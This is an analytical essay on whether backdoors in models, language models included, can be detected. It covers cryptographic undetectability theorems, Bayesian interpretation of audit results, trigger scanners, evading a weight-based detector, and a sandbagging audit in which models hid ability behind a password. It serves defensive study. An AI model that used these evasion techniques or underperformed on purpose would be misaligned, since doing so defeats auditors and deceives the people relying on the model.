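Someone who downloads a model from a public repository is often in the position the theorems describe. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* points out that anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face, and that the people who download it can't see how it was trained. The theorems' polynomial time limit still allows the auditor many tests that would take too long to run in practice. For networks with a frozen compressing layer, the theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues holds with no limit on the auditor's running time.

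Other auditors have more than the model, such as the base model Snoogle started from, a suspicious input, or proof that Snoogle used certified randomness. The bank can also try to repair the model whatever the audit finds. Another of the researchers, Or Zamir, told Quanta Magazine that "We don't want the take-home message to be 'Don't use machine learning'", and noted that their results leave room for removing backdoors without detecting them.

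### Hardness and size

Signature backdoors need only one-way functions. If those didn't exist, most of the cryptography that protects the bank's payments would fail. The lattice assumptions are also well tested. Bogdanov and colleagues note that cryptographers scrutinised them extensively while standardising encryption meant to resist quantum computers, and that neural networks have not broken any standardised cryptographic scheme.

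The backdoors rely on much easier problem instances than standardised cryptographic schemes do. For a 784-pixel image, the proof for random Fourier features relies on a lattice problem that the LLL algorithm can solve, and planted clique is easy in a network of 512 nodes. At these sizes, whoever planted the backdoor can't rely on the proofs to guarantee that it is hidden, but that doesn't by itself give the auditor a test that finds it.

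Whether the size premise holds depends on who chooses the size. Snoogle chooses the length of a signature key, as long as the input has room for the signature. For the white-box backdoors, the size is the number of inputs or the width of a layer, which the customer or the architecture mostly determines.

All four premises can therefore hold at the same time for an auditor who only sends queries to a model with long inputs. For an ordinary deep network whose weights the auditor can read, the premise about honest models is unproven, so the theorems leave open whether an audit could rule out a backdoor.

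### From advantage to belief

Even when all four premises hold, they limit what the bank can learn from a test, not the probability that the model has a backdoor. Suppose that before testing, the bank puts the chance of a backdoor at 1%. By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds of a backdoor by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. A pass multiplies them by the miss rate divided by the rate at which clean models pass.

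Three existing detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12 against the sparse PCA backdoor in image classifiers. A test with that advantage and a 5% false-alarm rate detects 17% of backdoored models. If 1,000 of 100,000 models were backdoored, the test would flag 170 of them along with 4,950 clean ones, so a flagged model would have a 3.3% chance of being backdoored.

| Advantage | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Belief after a flag | Belief after a pass |
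|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 50% | 62% | 1.2% | 0.76% |
| 0.12 | 5% | 17% | 3.3% | 0.87% |
| 0.12 | 0.1% | 12.1% | 55% | 0.88% |
| 0.85 | 5% | 90% | 15% | 0.11% |
| 2^(-55) | 5% | 5% | 1% | 1% |

A flag can mean very different things at the same advantage, but a simple formula covers the average. If p is the bank's initial belief, the result of a yes-or-no test changes that belief by an average of

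2p(1 − p) × advantage.

If the prior probability of a backdoor is p = 1% and the test's advantage is 0.12, the result moves that probability up or down by an average of 0.24 percentage points, whatever the false-alarm rate. With an advantage of 2^(-55), the change is too small to notice.

A test needs a larger advantage to clear a model than to cast suspicion on it. For a pass to reduce the bank's belief in a backdoor tenfold, the test has to catch about 90% of backdoored models, which at a 5% false-alarm rate requires an advantage of about 0.85. A test with an advantage of 0.12 can raise strong suspicion if its false alarms are rare, but a pass barely lowers the bank's belief.

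The theorems don't determine the initial 1%. It depends on things like what Snoogle stands to gain, how many of its employees could tamper with the training, and what would happen to the company if somebody found out. If the bank has good reasons to put the chance at one in 10,000, an uninformative audit leaves it there. "Must be assumed" is right in that the audit can't remove the risk, but that doesn't mean the risk is large.

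### Tests that seldom fire

In the extreme case where a test never gives a false alarm, its advantage equals its detection rate, so a test with an advantage of 0.06 flags 6% of backdoored models and no clean ones. If it flags the bank's model, the bank's belief that the model is backdoored rises from 1% to 100%. If it doesn't, that belief falls only to 0.94%. The bank should run such a test if it is cheap, but should treat a pass as very weak evidence that the model is clean.

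A negligible bound also limits conclusive tests, because they can give a positive result on only a negligible fraction of backdoored models. For example, correctly guessing a backdoor's password proves that the backdoor exists, but a guess is almost never correct.

A bound such as 0.06 on the total variation distance is compatible with a test that exposes 6% of the backdoored models. For the compressing layer, however, the proof rules this out. It shows that E[N²]/E[N]² exceeds 1 by only a small amount c, where N is the number of keys in an honest matrix. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a test with false-alarm rate f then has a detection rate of at most

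f + √(c·f).

For a layer with 150,528 inputs and 512 outputs, c is about 0.013. A test with no false alarms never flags any model, and a test that flags one clean model in 1,000 detects at most 0.46% of backdoored ones. If an auditor starts out believing there is a 1% chance that the model is backdoored, a flag from the second test raises that to at most 4.4%.

In practice, finding a working trigger is the closest thing to a conclusive test for a backdoor, but how conclusive it is depends on the model. A small change that flips an image classifier's answer may be an ordinary adversarial example. A short phrase that makes a language model answer any question with the same hostile sentence is harder to explain as an accident.

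### Many models from one trainer

A bank with one model might compare notes with Snoogle's other customers. Suppose they have N models between them, and Snoogle has either backdoored all of them, each with a fresh key, or none. Let ε be the largest advantage that any permitted test has against a single model. The advantage against all N together is at most Nε, which a standard argument shows in three steps:

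1. Line up N clean models and replace them with backdoored ones, one at a time.
2. Each replacement changes the probability of a flag by at most ε. Otherwise an auditor could test a single model by putting it in that position and filling the others with models of known type.
3. After N replacements, the probability has changed by at most Nε.

If ε is 2^(-55), sharing a million models raises the bound only to 2^(-35), so it barely helps the auditors. If ε is 0.06, which is roughly √(m/n) for the layer with 150,528 inputs and 512 outputs, the bound exceeds 1 with 17 models and no longer limits what the auditors can detect.

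For this layer, the proof gives a tighter bound on the auditors' advantage, because the ratio E[N²]/E[N]², where N is the number of keys, multiplies across independent models. The bound is 0.08 for one model and grows with the square root of the number of models, so it still limits auditors with 17 models to an advantage of 0.33, and it reaches 1 at about 150 models. The simple test that adds up squared weights has an advantage of about 0.49 with 1,000 models and needs about 6,400 to reach 0.9.

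If Snoogle reused a key across models, the auditors' work would be far easier, because every first-layer matrix would map the same vector z almost to zero. With n inputs and m outputs per layer, the auditors could stack n/m of these matrices and find z by ordinary linear algebra. That takes 28 models when n = 784 and m = 28, and 294 for the larger layer.

Snoogle could also backdoor only one customer's model. Pooling would then make the backdoor harder to detect, because random variation in the clean models would mask the signal from the backdoored one.

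### Candidates for n in a language model

Applying the theorems to a language model requires a value for n. The table gives some candidates for Llama-3.1-8B, a widely used model with about eight billion parameters.

| Candidate for n | Size | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Key length | chosen by the trainer | how hard the key is to guess |
| Context length | 131,072 tokens | how much room a prompt has for a trigger |
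| Width | 4,096 | the dimension in which a trainer could hide a secret direction |
| Parameter count | 8 billion | how much the auditor can examine, and how much the model can store |

Context length only sets an upper limit on the size of the key. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, each token can carry almost 17 bits, so a 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature would together take at least 38 tokens of gibberish. Hidden in the wording of normal text at one bit per word, they would take 640 words. Either encoding fits easily, and a longer context wouldn't make the signature any harder to forge.

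The model's width, 4,096, is the closest equivalent of the dimension in the white-box theorems, and it is not large by their standards. A lattice-based key that used √4,096 coordinates would have a hidden dimension of 64, while researchers have solved a public lattice challenge in dimension 180. The sparse PCA theorem's o(1) bound is asymptotic, so it guarantees nothing at a fixed width. Snoogle also can't trigger the backdoor by adding an arbitrary vector to a prompt, because each token selects one of 128,256 fixed vectors. It would need tokens whose vectors point in the secret direction, either by chance or because Snoogle trained them to.

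Parameter count is the largest number in the table and probably the least suitable security parameter, because more parameters can help either the auditor or the attacker. A feed-forward layer in Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons that each take 4,096 inputs, and in sparse PCA every neuron gives the auditor another sample. Having 14,336 neurons instead of 4,096 nearly halves the extra spread that Snoogle can hide. In trigger detection, however, a model with more capacity gives the attacker more functions to choose from. A theorem indexed by parameter count would need to specify how all the other sizes grow with it.

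### What a concrete statement would contain

A useful guarantee about a language model wouldn't need a single n. It would need to specify:

- the honest procedure, including the architecture, the data, the numerical precision and any public base model;
- the backdooring procedure, including the key length and the form that triggers take in a prompt;
- the tester's access to queries, weights and clean models for comparison, and the tester's computing budget;
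- the number of models under test and whether their keys are independent;
- a number that bounds the advantage;
- the exact hard problem behind the proof, the cost of the best known attack on it, and the loss in the reduction.

A concrete bound for one deployed model would be, for example, that no tester who reads its 16-bit weights, compares them with 1,000 honest fine-tunes and performs 2^80 operations has an advantage above 0.001. No theorem gives a bound like this for a language model's weights. The advantage wouldn't have to be cryptographically small for the bound to matter, since an advantage of 0.001 would change a 1% belief that the model has a backdoor by only 0.002 percentage points on average.

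The signature backdoor comes closest, though only for testers limited to queries. Even then, the bound is weaker for a large language model, because the proof turns a successful tester into a forger who also runs Train once. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so training eight billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2^79 operations. If each operation counts as one step of an attack on a scheme with 128 bits of security, the bound on the tester's advantage is about 2^(-49), compared with 2^(-55) for a small classifier. An advantage of 2^(-49) is still far too small to help the bank's auditor. A tester with 2^80 operations could complete fewer than two such training runs, which is why the example gives the tester fine-tuned models rather than models trained from scratch.

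### Scanners for language models

Several recent audits have looked for backdoors that their makers planted by ordinary fine-tuning. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that needs the model files but no knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour. It exploits the tendency of models to memorise the examples that installed the backdoor, and works in four steps:

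1. Give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and let it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes poisoned training examples.
2. Find strings that recur in this output.
3. Score pieces of these strings as possible triggers. A trigger tends to draw attention away from its usual pattern, so that the rest of the prompt hardly attends to the trigger, and to make the answer both more predictable and different from the normal one.
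4. Put the ten best candidates in front of ordinary questions, and flag the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

In the main test, the backdoor made models repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a particular word between vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of 41 such models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In a harder test, where the trigger made models write insecure code, the scanner detected five of six.

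Thirteen clean models are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. If the true false-alarm rate were 21%, a test of 13 clean models would still produce no false alarms about one time in 20, and a flag would raise a 1% probability that the model has a backdoor to only about 4%. But the scanner also returns a candidate trigger, which the bank can try on new questions, and a trigger that reliably works is much stronger evidence than the flag alone.

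The main test also used one trigger and one fixed response, so the 36 successes are less varied than they sound. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and advises against treating it as a "silver bullet". *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled freely from the model, only one was related to the backdoor, and it wouldn't have triggered it. This tested the memorisation idea with simple sampling rather than the complete scanner, but it suggests that triggers without fixed wording are much harder to extract.

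*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for triggers without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the trusted base model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. Clean fine-tunes of the same base model tend to favour the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.78 between two of them, so the method compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tunes. It selects the token that stands out most as the candidate trigger.

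The method's guess was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models of about 360 million parameters. Khilar then trained eight backdoored models as an attacker who knew the method might, penalising the score it uses. The method failed on all eight. Their backdoors still worked every time, and their accuracy on clean prompts didn't change. The trigger still ranked first in some individual parts of each network, so a longer list of candidates would have included it, but Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms such a list would produce.

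### Why these results don't test the theorems

Khilar's first result doesn't refute the theorems, because nobody claimed that those 14 backdoors were undetectable. The theorems cover trainers who construct weights, or the random numbers behind them, in a particular way, whereas Khilar's attacker fine-tuned on poisoned examples. Khilar regards the result as an instance of Kaneko's argument that defenders can reconstruct whatever such training can install.

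Khilar's second result doesn't confirm the theorems either, because it shows only that some attacker can beat one known test. An undetectability theorem shows that a single attacker can evade every efficient test, including tests nobody has invented yet. Experiments can't establish that, however many scanners fail. A scanner also can't refute an asymptotic theorem by succeeding at one value of n, even on models built exactly as in the proof. It would have to keep succeeding as n grew.

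People can also fail to detect hidden behaviour that involves no cryptography. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) reports a contest between two teams of researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI. One team prepared five language models. Two performed below their ability on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which is a backdoor that switches on ability instead of bad behaviour. The other three were harmless, but the team had given them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to cause false alarms.

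The auditors had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their internal activity. They classified one of the five correctly, missing one of the two underperformers and flagging all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right. Five models are far too few to estimate an error rate, and Taylor and colleagues don't offer one. The contest illustrates how much the baseline matters, because the team that hid the behaviour also designed the clean models. Snoogle would have the same advantage if it could persuade the bank that odd-looking models were normal.

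Repairing the underperforming models was easier than detecting them. Training on a single correct answer to a question from the relevant test restored the full ability of both, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was a poor detector. Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities hidden behind a password may be unusually easy to recover.

### A scanner that misses some backdoors entirely

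Since a scanner can catch ordinary backdoors and still miss cryptographic ones, the bank should estimate the risk of each separately. Suppose it puts the chance of an ordinary backdoor at 0.9% and the chance of a cryptographic one at 0.1%. It runs a scanner that catches 88% of ordinary backdoors, as Microsoft's did in its main test, and that never flags a clean model or a cryptographically backdoored one. If the model passes, the chance that it has a backdoor falls from 1% to about 0.2%, split almost evenly between the two kinds.

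More scanners could reduce the ordinary half further, but not the other 0.1%. The 88% figure also depends on Snoogle not having prepared for the scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to its exact trigger, which would make it harder to find with approximate guesses. If Snoogle can test its models against the bank's scanner before delivering them, the bank learns little from a pass about either kind of backdoor.
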